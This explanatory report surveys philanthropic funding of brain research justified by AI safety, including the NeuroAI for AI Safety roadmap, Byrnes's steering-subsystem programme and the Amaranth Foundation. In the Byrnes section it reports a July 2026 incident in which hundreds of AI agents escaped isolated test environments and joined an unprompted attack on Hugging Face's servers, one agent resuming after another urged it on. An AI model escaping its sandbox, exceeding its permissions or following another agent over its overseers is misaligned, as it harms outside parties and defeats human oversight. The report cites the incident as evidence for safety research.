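# Philanthropic funding of neuroscience for AI safety

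## What counts as neuroscience funded for AI safety

Safety-motivated neuroscience is brain research whose funder says it is meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. The few funders are mostly private foundations and small grant programmes. They pay for work including maps of animal brains, recordings of neurons and computer models built from both. Much of this research also has medical or purely scientific backers, so any estimate of total spending depends on which funding is counted.

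AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) says the technical side of the field aims to make AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Another part is interpretability, which explains how an AI model works by examining its internal activity and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Funders who support neuroscience for AI safety usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

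The usual argument for studying brains to make AI safer starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with situations unlike anything in their past, work out what others mean from ambiguous instructions, and often cooperate. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, attribute these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and hope that engineers can build some of them into machines. They acknowledge that humans also wage war and favour their own kind, so they propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception.

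Three kinds of brain research recur in the funders' plans. Connectomics maps the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them; the finished map is a connectome. A digital twin is a model trained on neural recordings to predict how a brain area or an animal responds to new inputs. Whole brain emulation, the most ambitious of the three, is a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that an emulation must produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

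### The counting rule

Funding counts in this report if a philanthropic funder provides it for brain research and itself gives AI safety as a reason.

A philanthropic grant is private money that a person or foundation gives away without taking a stake or expecting a profit. A public grant comes out of taxes, through an agency such as the US National Science Foundation. An investment buys a share of a company. In practice, gifts and investments can fund closely connected organizations. Forest Neurotech, founded in 2023 to build ultrasound tools for imaging the whole brain, is a focused research organization, a non-profit team funded for a fixed term to build one scientific tool or dataset. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) reports that Forest's team then helped to found a company, Merge Labs, which launched in 2026 with $252 million at a valuation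 of $850 million. A gift to Forest could count if the donor named AI safety as a reason, but the $252 million could not, because it was an investment, whatever the investors believed about AI.

The requirement of a safety reason distinguishes this subject from NeuroAI, the much larger body of research that applies neuroscience to AI, or AI to neuroscience, for any purpose. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), for example, grew out of a workshop that the National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. Its contributors look to the brain for ways to build AI that handles the physical world better, learns more robustly, and needs less energy and data. The work falls outside this subject because its aims are capability and efficiency, and because a public agency rather than a philanthropy convened the workshop.

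Funders often give several reasons for a grant, so a single total would be misleading. The strict count is philanthropic money for brain research where AI safety is the main stated reason for the grant or programme. The broad count also includes philanthropic money for brain research where AI safety is one of several stated reasons. Any money from Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* that goes to brain research belongs in the strict count, because the programme's title states its AI safety purpose. A grant for a connectome meant to help both psychiatry and AI alignment would belong only in the broad count.

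Foreign aid statistics have used a similar division since 1998. Officials tag each aid project with a "Rio marker" for climate. A "principal" mark means the project would not have happened without its climate objective, while a "significant" mark is for projects where climate matters less, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*. Carbon Brief's *COP29* reports that most governments say they count principal projects in full. The strict count is looser than the principal mark, since a funder can call safety its main reason for a grant it would have been willing to make anyway. The broad count includes all of a brain research grant even if safety was a minor consideration, so it works best as an upper estimate.

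### The gift to MIT

In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $3 million over two years to Ed Boyden's Synthetic Neurobiology Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for work on expansion microscopy. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres, and a synapse, the junction between two neurons, can be that small. Boyden's group infuses brain tissue with a polymer that swells and pulls its structures apart, so that a cheap microscope can distinguish them. Open Philanthropy classified the grant as scientific research and hoped the method would map, at a far lower cost than existing technology allowed, how neurons in vertebrate brains connect (*Massachusetts Institute of Technology — Synthetic Neurobiology Group*, 2018).

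Earlier, in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the same group $2.97 million over two years. In a long public explanation, it estimated that mapping one mouse connectome with existing techniques would cost about $1 billion, and that success might reduce the cost to tens of millions. It had medical and scientific benefits in mind, namely better research on Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and fewer plausible theories for neuroscientists to test.

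Open Philanthropy did discuss AI risk, but as a possible drawback. Someone had argued to its staff that faster brain mapping could speed up AI and leave less time for safety research, or could push AI towards brain-like designs whose long-term risks would be harder to manage. Open Philanthropy considered these arguments highly speculative. Dario Amodei, the scientific adviser who had recommended Boyden's lab and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, expected advances in neuroscience to have limited consequences for AI. The staff added that one could plausibly argue the research would instead reduce the risk, but none of these considerations influenced the decision.

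So neither gift enters even the broad count, which leaves out $5.97 million of brain-mapping money. Yet people now defend very similar tools on safety grounds. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit, combines expansion microscopy with protein labels that act as barcodes for individual neurons. In 2025 its head and a co-founder of Convergent Research, the organisation behind it, argued in the Institute for Progress' *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that wiring maps of mammalian reward circuits could help engineers design the motives of AI systems. They asked Congress for $150 million over five years, which would not count because it would be public money. If a foundation gave the same sum for the same reasons, it would enter the broad count, because the proposal cites mental illness as well as alignment.

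Funders also support Boyden's techniques for medical reasons. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — Alzheimer's Disease Research (Ed Boyden)* describes a grant for studying resilience to Alzheimer's with a molecular visualization method that Boyden developed. Identifying safety-motivated funding therefore requires checking the funder's stated reason for each grant, not just the technique or laboratory it supports.

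### Four traps in adding up the money

Funders announce money at different stages. A pledge is a public promise, a commitment is a decision or agreement to pay, and a payment is money the recipient has received. Totals often combine these. Amaranth Foundation's *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience* reports that the foundation has "donated and committed" over $50 million "in the past few years". That figure doesn't show how much has been paid or in which years, and it includes research on ageing and the genetics of centenarians. It therefore shows that the foundation is a substantial funder but is poor evidence of its annual spending on making AI safer.

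Funding totals are also hard to compare because some cover one year and others cover ten. The 2018 gift to MIT averages $1.5 million a year. According to Neurotech Futures, the Astera Institute, a private research funder, has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to research, fellowships and investments. That averages over $100 million a year, of which only some may concern brains or safety. Comparing either total with a government agency's annual budget would overstate it, tenfold in Astera's case. Dividing by the number of years gives only an approximation, because spending can be uneven. Of the $150 million that the two connectomics advocates want from Congress, about $50 million is for microscopes, robots and storage, and they would begin buying the microscopes in the first year.

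Regranting, in which a donor funds an intermediary that chooses the recipients, makes it easy to count the same money twice. In AI safety funding more generally, for example, FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* programme runs on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, so adding together both organisations' grants would count that money twice. Double counting can also happen without an intermediary. Good Ventures' *MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group — Brain Mapping Research (Ed Boyden)* lists the same $3 million gift that Open Philanthropy lists on its own site, because Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Counting both listings as separate gifts would give a total of $6 million.

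Pooled funds are also hard to classify because they can mix philanthropic and corporate money. The AI Safety Fund's more than $10 million came partly from philanthropists and partly from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If such a fund paid for brain research, only the philanthropists' share would qualify. It is cleanest to count regranted money once, at the grant that reaches the researchers, because that grant shows what the money bought, and then to trace the money back to check who paid.

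The last of the four problems is general support, where a donor may fund an organisation or a broad programme of which brain research is only a part. Foresight Institute reports in *Fund the science and technology of the future* that its AI safety grants have totalled between $2 million and $5 million a year since August 2023. Several fields share the money, including secure AI, longevity biotechnology and neurotechnology, which covers brain-computer interfaces as well as research on how brains work. Unless the funder publishes a breakdown, the full amount is only an upper limit on its spending on brain research, which could be a small fraction of the total.

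### Why stated motive is an imperfect test

All of this depends on the reasons funders give, and both funders and the researchers who apply to them have an incentive to choose their words strategically. Neurotech Futures, in an issue produced with the neurotechnology arm of the company Protocol Labs, expects the AI boom to bring a wave of new philanthropy and advises the field to frame projects so that they appeal to donors worried about AGI. This is ordinary fundraising advice, but it means that a laboratory could describe its existing work as AI safety without changing it.

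One project concerns the roundworm *C. elegans*, a standard laboratory animal with about 300 neurons. The researchers plan to control and measure how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. According to the description the Foresight Institute published, this would help make AI systems more predictable and controllable and would "contribute directly to AI safety". That may be true, but the researchers could propose the same experiments to a funder of basic neuroscience without mentioning AI.

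The record of the Rio markers suggests how unreliable such labels can be. According to Development Initiatives, the share of bilateral aid marked as climate-related rose from 7% to 27% after 2009. It also mentions a study that found projects relabelled as climate finance halfway through. The Center for Global Development has asked whether the rise reflects new activity or donors claiming climate credit for existing work. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues reviewed all 5,200 projects that donors had reported as related to climate adaptation for 2012. They concluded in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* that the lack of independent quality control made the data "almost entirely unreliable".

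The comparison probably overstates the danger from funders. Governments gain from high climate figures because they use them in their reports to the United Nations, whereas a private foundation that pays for brain research has no such target to meet. Applicants' incentives are closer to those of the governments, because a grant may depend on the label. Nobody independent checks the labels in this field either.

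Labels also change with a funder's strategy. Foresight has said it is shifting the focus of its neurotechnology grant for safe AI, and its 2026 call for proposals, *AI-first science*, groups "neuro" with biology and nanotechnology under a heading about speeding up science. The same neuroscience project might fit the strict count under the old call and neither count under the new one. Both counts would also miss money from a donor who funds a connectome partly out of concern about AI risk but mentions only medicine in public.

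The alternatives are worse, though. Sorting grants by topic would include much ordinary neuroscience, since doctors and basic scientists want the same maps and recordings. It would also count Open Philanthropy's two gifts to MIT as money for AI safety, even though the staff had considered AI safety and decided it was not a reason to make the gifts. Sorting grants by whether the research will make AI safer would require answering a question that the funders themselves dispute.

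## The research that funders are asked to support

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about 100 pages, is the fullest account of what brain research might do for AI safety. The Amaranth Foundation released it in November 2024, and its 15 authors revised it in April 2025. Three of them, including Patrick Mineault, who led the work, were on the foundation's staff. Mineault and colleagues wrote it for neuroscientists who might work on AI safety and for AI safety funders who might pay for neuroscience.

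Some of the other authors work at organisations that could expect to receive such money. Andrew Payne is at the connectomics non-profit E11 Bio, and Adam Marblestone is at Convergent Research. The rest come from universities and research institutes. The roadmap is therefore partly a funding pitch, though it also includes several results that count against its proposals.

The paper sorts the proposals with a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means that an AI system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, or at least fails harmlessly. Specification means giving the system the goal its makers intend. Assurance means being able to check that it works as intended. The paper adds a fourth category, simulation, for proposals that would copy a whole mind in the hope of copying its safe qualities too. The first version had seven proposals, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist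 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, later contributed an eighth.

### Digital twins of the senses

The most concrete proposal starts from a weakness in image recognition. By adding noise too faint for a person to notice, an attacker can make a model confidently label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on many doctored images with the correct labels. The most robust models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, took about as much computing to train as the language model GPT-3.5, but people still do better.

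To find out how animals avoid such mistakes, researchers show a mouse thousands of natural images while recording thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. They then train a neural network to predict the neurons' responses. The network's core turns each image into a set of features that all the neurons share, and a separate readout for each neuron weights those features to predict how strongly it will fire. This digital twin can stand in for the animal in experiments that are impossible in living tissue, and researchers can study how it works with interpretability methods.

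Mineault and colleagues used ten published studies to estimate how much recording a good twin needs. They fitted the curve

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

where t is the recording time, a and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. FEVE, the fraction of explainable variance explained, is the share of a neuron's predictable behaviour that the model captures. On this curve, reaching 80% takes about 3 hours of recording in the primary visual cortex of a macaque monkey, 8 hours in that of a mouse, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area of the macaque. A session with Neuropixels, the leading type of silicon probe, lasts 3 to 4 hours at most.

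Pooling data from several animals reduces the recording time needed from each new one. In one study, a core trained on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. But if a core's features can account for only 60% of a neuron's behaviour, no amount of further recording will take the model past 60%. Cores also improve much more slowly with extra data than readouts do.

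A good digital twin does not by itself make an AI system safer. Several groups have trained image classifiers while pushing their internal activity to resemble that of recorded neurons, and they report accuracy gains of 9% to 37% on corrupted or adversarial images. Most of them compared their models with networks that had no defences. A harder test used a small artificial dataset, with a robust "teacher" network in place of the brain. With the least training data, an ordinary student network got 45% of adversarial inputs right. A student that also matched the teacher's internal activity got 62%, but adversarial training alone reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most 1%, about as much as doubling the computing would. Recordings from real neurons are noisy, and on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the teacher's activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it.

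The paper concludes that neural data offer only a narrow direct path to robustness. It sees more promise in understanding how brains form robust representations, which could inspire new algorithms. For this work, it calls for recordings of neurons responding to adversarial images, since few exist, and large experiments on how people see such images.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes disagreement among neuroscientists over whether large models that predict brain responses, such as digital twins, will help explain how brains work. A twin could predict the activity of every neuron and still be as hard to understand as the brain it imitates, although researchers can at least examine all of its connections and repeat any experiment on it.

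### Simulating whole brains

Two proposals aim at simulation. The first, the embodied digital twin, is a model trained on animals' neural activity, behaviour and body measurements. It learns to predict the next moment of these data from the preceding ones, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Engineers would then connect it to a virtual body in a physics simulator and train it further there. One suggested measure of success is whether a judge can tell the virtual animal from a real one.

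Data are the main obstacle. Researchers can record most neurons at once only in very small animals such as *C. elegans* and the zebrafish. Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data of all kinds, but in DANDI, a large public archive, ten datasets supply over 94% of the single-neuron recordings. The twin would also be safer than other systems trained by imitation only if neural data and a body constrain it enough to exclude most unsafe forms of intelligence, and this assumption is untested.

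To build a biophysically detailed model of a brain, researchers would take a connectome (a map of the brain's wiring), add measurements of how each type of neuron behaves electrically and chemically, and simulate the result. The proposal overlaps with whole brain emulation, and its proponents hope that a close enough copy of a human brain would have human values.

Such models vary greatly in detail. The simplest treat a neuron as a point that adds up incoming signals, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. One group used the fly connectome to simulate the whole brain this way and reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that carry electric charge across its membrane. Simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 of these neurons takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. Nobody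 yet knows how much of this detail a model needs to preserve the properties that matter for safety.

Mineault and colleagues consider data, rather than computing power, the main bottleneck in simulating a brain, since other researchers have already simulated networks of simple neurons as large as the human brain. Most connectomes show which neurons connect but not how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or how chemicals such as dopamine alter it. In *C. elegans*, signals also travel outside the synapses, so the wiring alone gives wrong predictions. Measuring every cell and synapse in one brain is impractical, so Mineault and colleagues suggest measuring samples of each cell type and training a model to infer the rest from microscope images.

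The roadmap's only large cost figures are for connectomes. It extrapolates from existing electron microscopy to a cost of $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain, but suggests that newer optical methods might do it for under $1 billion within ten years. For a mouse, it cites an estimate of $7 million per brain after $10 million of initial spending. The low figures depend on molecular barcodes removing the need to correct the maps by hand. The roadmap also acknowledges that the difficulties have made this approach unappealing to anyone looking less than seven years ahead.

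The Human Brain Project gives another reason for caution. This ten-year European programme, with a budget of about a billion euros, set out to simulate rodent and human brains. Its founder, Henry Markram, lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building software and databases. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, blames poor governance and a purely computational approach for the project's problems. The tools to measure many of the details in the simulations did not exist, and the project never planned to measure them. Projects that built tools and atlases did far better in the same decade. That record supports the roadmap's emphasis on collecting data first and suggests that its proposal to simulate a whole mouse cortex is the riskier part of the plan.

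### Inferring what the brain rewards

An AI system learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss function, a number that measures how far it falls short of its goal. In reinforcement learning, it tries to increase a reward instead. The specification problem is largely the difficulty of choosing the loss or reward well. One proposal is to study whether researchers could discover the brain's equivalents and give AI systems a selection of them. A familiar thought experiment, in which an AI turns the whole world into paper clips, illustrates how this might help. The AI's reward for each paper clip never shrinks, whereas food becomes less rewarding to an animal as it eats. An AI with a similar drive would get less and less reward from each further paper clip.

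One way to look for the brain's loss functions is to train networks on different objectives and see which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. This has gone badly. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark for these matches, scores on nine visual datasets stayed flat for six years. Networks trained on different objectives can also match the brain equally well, so a good match doesn't reveal which objective the brain has. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well in people listening to podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English.

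Another way uses dopamine. Many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. The standard formula is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where δ is the error and r is the reward just received. V(s) is the future reward the animal expects from its present situation, V(s′) is the same for the situation that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A researcher who measured δ and could estimate the expectations could solve for r, and so learn what the brain treats as rewarding. Mineault and colleagues would combine this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because many different rewards can explain the same choices, and dopamine recordings might narrow the options.

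Real rewards are more complicated than the formula because an animal has several drives at once, which vary in strength with its internal state and change over its life. Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals. The best evidence about learned rewards comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. So a brain can turn something it learned from another animal into a reward, as people may do with cultural values. Researchers know much less about affection, parental care and other social drives. One proposal is to use connectomes of flies and mice to find which brain areas send signals to the dopamine neurons.

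### Steven Byrnes's programme

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed the most specific version of this idea. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and by his rough estimate takes up 96% of the brain, starts out almost empty and learns during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that are largely fixed by genes. It produces drives such as hunger and sends the learning subsystem the rewards and corrections it learns from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as "a teacher inside the same brain".

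Byrnes considers an adult's cortex too complex to decode directly, because decades of learning have shaped it. The steering circuits should be much simpler, so he wants researchers to study those and work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions. He wants them to edit these drives before building them into AGI, because people also have drives towards aggression and power.

It is hard to explain how simple circuits produce concern for other people. The hypothalamus can respond to a chemical sign of hunger, but it has no built-in detector for a friend's embarrassment, a concept that the cortex must first learn. Somehow the fixed circuits come to reward or punish thoughts that involve such learned concepts, and experiments on social behaviour in animals could help to show how. Recent cell atlases of the brain give some indirect support for looking below the cortex. They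 found most of the genetic variety among cell types there, as one might expect if many special-purpose circuits had evolved in those regions, although this variety doesn't show what the cells compute.

Even a complete list of drives might not be enough. People with ordinary human drives do great harm, and learned rewards depend heavily on upbringing, so the same drives could produce different values in a machine with no childhood. Designers may also prefer to try motivating an AGI more directly. *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview with Byrnes, calls this "controlled AGI" and distinguishes it from "social-instinct AGI", which would have humanlike social drives. Research on social drives matters mainly for social-instinct AGI.

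The programme also depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. Byrnes is concerned with future systems that learn as brains do and have an explicit reward function. *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety* includes the argument that today's language models are not AGI and have large gaps in long-range planning and action. Events have weakened that argument. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of their isolated environments during a cybersecurity test, and roughly 700 of them joined, without being told to, an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Existing systems can evidently act without supervision for long enough to do serious harm.

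Zador describes the incident in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) and draws a lesson that favours research on drives. One agent wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm, then went back to work when another agent urged it on. In Zador's terms, the agent knew the action was harmful, because it represented that fact internally, but did not care, because the fact did not change its behaviour. He points out that in animals a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system. That makes the research relevant to language models too, but so far only by analogy.

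### The other four proposals

One proposal is to build better cognitive architectures, which are explicit models of how a mind represents the world, reasons and decides. Developers would collect data mostly from people and animals performing large sets of tasks, along with some brain recordings, and use it to train three linked models. The first predicts behaviour, the second writes a readable program that could explain it, and the third carries out the reasoning in that program with limited computing power. The proposal is listed under simulation and assurance because engineers could check each part separately. It would need costly data, a lot of computing power, and a programming language about as hard to develop as PyTorch, the software behind much of modern AI.

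Another proposal is to train existing AI models further on human brain data, so that they learn something about how people reach an answer as well as the answer itself. This addresses specification and robustness. Speech models trained on brain scans of people listening to stories improved at tasks that depend on meaning. Language models trained on scans of people making moral decisions showed no benefit, perhaps because there were too few data. Behavioural data are also much cheaper to collect than brain recordings. By one rough estimate, a person's actions carry at most 10 bits of information per second. Implanted electrodes have reached 13 bits per second when decoding speech, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, has reached about 7 when decoding text. Brain data are most likely to be worth the cost for things that can't be seen in behaviour, such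 as intent.

Zador's own proposal, the evolutionary curriculum, needs few brain recordings. Developers would train artificial agents on tasks in roughly the order they arose in evolution, from movement to escaping predators, cooperating and using tools. Each generation would pass on a compressed version of its network, much as a genome of about one gigabyte holds the rules for building a far more complicated brain. The proposal is aimed at specification, because agents that share basic social mechanisms with people might be easier to align, as dogs were easier to domesticate.

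Zador illustrates the advantage with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices, which have about a million possible combinations. Four known waypoints split the search into five stages of 16 combinations each, or 80 in all. This shortens the search only if someone knows the right waypoints, and choosing tasks that mirror evolution is one of the problems he leaves open.

The last proposal applies the methods of neuroscience to interpretability, and so to assurance. Researchers would study the activity and weights of AI models to develop better tools for examining them. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into simpler features, resemble a technique that neuroscientists had long used. The authors suspect that AI researchers may already have absorbed much of what neuroscience can teach them, because many of its methods exist to deal with noisy and partial recordings, which AI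 researchers don't face. They see more unexplored potential in applying interpretability tools to neuroscience. A grant to study only AI models is not brain research, so it belongs in neither the strict nor the broad count of funding.

### Who would do the work

Mineault and colleagues name five projects that they think coordinated teams could take on within seven years:

- devices that record far more neurons at once, including long-lasting electrodes and functional ultrasound, which images activity through blood flow
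- large recordings of brain activity in animals and people during natural behaviour
- virtual animals with detailed bodies and surroundings, which could also host the evolutionary curriculum
- reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simple neurons
- general-purpose models that simulate neural activity across many species

The authors suggest that a national laboratory, a focused research organization, a research non-profit or an ambitious start-up could take on such projects, but they don't say which would suit each project. The recording devices and the circuit reconstruction seem the best fit for a focused research organization, because each would produce a tool or dataset that other laboratories could use. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault gives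 E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech as examples of focused research organizations already building such tools.

Ordinary academic grants would suit work that depends more on ideas than on equipment. The paper's examples include using neural data to improve robustness, developing better interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks for AI systems that represent the world as people do.

The roadmap includes no cost estimates for the five large projects it proposes, so a funder can't tell from it how much money would be useful. The closest thing to a budget is the 2025 request to Congress for $150 million over five years, which covered only connectomics.

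### Is neuroscience too slow?

Critics doubt that any of this can arrive in time, and the roadmap's own figures show why. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while computing power for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. The table applies these rates to the 25 months since the roadmap appeared and to its seven-year horizon. It also includes the two-year doubling time that, by the roadmap's estimate, electrodes could reach with enough money.

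| | Doubling time | Growth from November 2024 to December 2026 | Growth over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode recording | 5.2 years | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Electrode recording, authors' target | 2 years | 2.1 times | 11 times |
| Imaging | 1.6 years | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| AI computing, slower estimate | 10 months | 5.7 times | 340 times |
| AI computing, faster estimate | 6 months | 18 times | 16,000 times |

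Even the target is far beyond what electrodes can achieve. The problem is worse for digital twins than this gap suggests, because their accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the data increase by a given factor. Meanwhile, the danger has become less hypothetical. Mineault's article for The Transmitter treated an AI agent acting harmfully on its own as a future risk, but by July 2026 hundreds of agents were attacking a real company.

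One reply is that neuroscience doesn't have to grow as fast as AI, because one clear finding about how drives control behaviour could be useful however few neurons it took to discover. AI also speeds up the research by analysing recordings faster, though animals still take time to grow, learn and behave. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and benefit from it in the long term. That is encouraging for neuroscientists but awkward for safety funders, who need neuroscience to help AI soon.

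Mineault reported in August 2026 that researchers had better atlases, tools and models than before, thanks partly to AI, but that their funding was unstable. He added that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally meet its goals, "especially on decades-long timelines", though AI safety may not have decades. Another defence in the roadmap is that better tools would benefit neuroscience and medicine even if they did nothing for AI. This is a good reason to fund the tools, though not on safety grounds.

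The objection doesn't apply equally to all eight proposals. Interpretability methods need no new brain recordings, and researchers can test fine-tuning on existing brain scans. Simulating a human brain needs almost everything at once, so it is the hardest to defend on these timescales. Research on innate drives falls in between, since studying a few well-chosen mouse circuits might be enough to test an idea.

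### Could it make AI more capable instead?

Another worry is that successful research might make AI more powerful before making it safer. The roadmap treats this more seriously than Open Philanthropy's staff did in 2016. It acknowledges that NeuroAI has historically concentrated on capabilities, and it favors approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

Several of the proposals would nonetheless make AI both safer and more capable. Zador presents the evolutionary curriculum as a way to make AI learn from less data and act more independently, and the section on cognitive architectures describes future systems that would be safer and more capable. A robot that copes with unfamiliar surroundings is more useful as well as less likely to cause an accident. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Byrnes argues that imitating the brain may be the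 most plausible route to AGI. If he is right, publishing research on how the brain learns could speed up the development of the systems he worries about.

A few more neuroscience grants may not speed up AI development much, because engineers achieved the largest recent advance in AI without copying the brain closely. That advance was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador calls transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" because they look so little like anything he expects to find in a brain. But this also weakens the case for funding, since developers who can ignore neuroscience when they build more capable systems may ignore it when they make them safe. And the two fields may be drawing closer again, since a citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining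 the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found a real connection between them that was gaining momentum.

Byrnes's division of the brain suggests that funders would do better to choose each project by what it would reveal. Work on how the cortex learns could help anyone build a stronger learner. Work on the hypothalamus and brainstem is more likely to reveal where motives come from, which matters for alignment and adds less to ability. The boundary is imperfect, because better rewards can also make a system learn faster. Still, by this test, a study of social drives in mice looks safer to support than the evolutionary curriculum, even though both appear in the same roadmap.

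## The Amaranth Foundation

James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, funds the Amaranth Foundation, which released the roadmap. He set it up in July 2021, according to *James Fickel*, a short profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club. The foundation aims to make the transition to AGI safe and help people live longer. It accepts applications from university laboratories, focused research teams, start-ups and individuals.

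When Amaranth announced the roadmap, it called NeuroAI "a differential path to building safer AI systems". In AI safety, "differential" usually describes work that improves safety more than it improves capability. Amaranth claimed that large-scale data collection could greatly speed up progress on this path in under seven years. It also said the intermediate steps would let neuroscientists experiment on simulated brains and would bring new neurotechnology into use sooner.

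A better recording device might serve both of the Amaranth Foundation's aims, AI safety and medicine, so the foundation's motives are hard to separate. The mission statement on its homepage mentions longevity and neuroscience but not AGI, although further down the page Patrick Mineault's job includes "creating a path toward safe AI by learning from the brain".

### What the published totals cover

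The Amaranth Foundation's homepage lists over $50 million in gifts and commitments across four areas: neuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of centenarians, and new neurotechnology. A later page lists nearly $100 million in grants, plus over $250 million in investments made with Starbloom Capital.

The two grant figures are compatible because "over $50 million" is a minimum and Amaranth kept making grants after publishing it. Neither figure comes with a breakdown by recipient.

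The $250 million consists of investments, not grants. Starbloom, Amaranth's sister organisation, buys stakes in companies working on longevity, neuroAI and other new industries. The two share a chief operating officer, and Amaranth's head of longevity also oversees a portfolio at Starbloom. One of Starbloom's companies, Bexorg (2025), studies whole human brains after death to find better drugs for brain diseases. It announced a $23 million funding round in October 2025, with Starbloom among several investors. Both counts exclude that money because it is an investment. Amaranth's grants and investments together would total about $350 million, more than three times what it has given away.

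Convergent Research listed Fickel personally, not the foundation, among four donors who together gave Forest Neurotech $18 million. Amaranth also lists Forest among the projects it backs, so the two listings may refer to the same money.

### The Enigma Project

Amaranth's best-known neuroAI grant supports Stanford University's Enigma Project, which is building a large model of how brains process visual information. Its leaders at launch were the neuroscientists Andreas Tolias and Tirin Moore, the machine learning researcher Sophia Sanborn, and Barun Dutta of imec, a Belgian microchip research centre. A Stanford fund named after Fickel pays for some of the work. Amaranth's homepage does not list the grant's amount.

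Researchers on the project simultaneously record what an animal sees, how its neurons respond, and what it does. For an earlier digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, Tolias's group showed mice action movies. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the group chose them as the closest available substitute for what a mouse might see in nature. Enigma's data now come from more than 300 mice, and its researchers also study monkeys.

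Much of the material comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded MICrONS, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*. Amaranth's grant therefore builds on public spending that neither count includes, and a similar project without such data would cost much more.

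The model is a transformer that learns from brain recordings, video and behaviour instead of text. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes a version with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The team first used 8 specialised AI chips for training, and later 64. By the time of Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an interview about the university's computing cluster, the team was using 128 chips to train models with several billion parameters on over 200 billion data points from MICrONS. The main bottleneck was loading the data as fast as the chips could process it.

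This work tests the roadmap's finding that extra data improve a digital twin's shared core only slowly. Enigma's approach is to increase model size, the amount of recording and computing power together. The team has plotted the model's prediction error against computing power for several model sizes and amounts of recording, as language model developers do when deciding how large a model to train.

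### From prediction to explanation

In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to explain in ordinary English what individual neurons respond to. They acknowledge support from the James Fickel Enigma Project Fund, which makes the paper the clearest example of research Fickel has funded.

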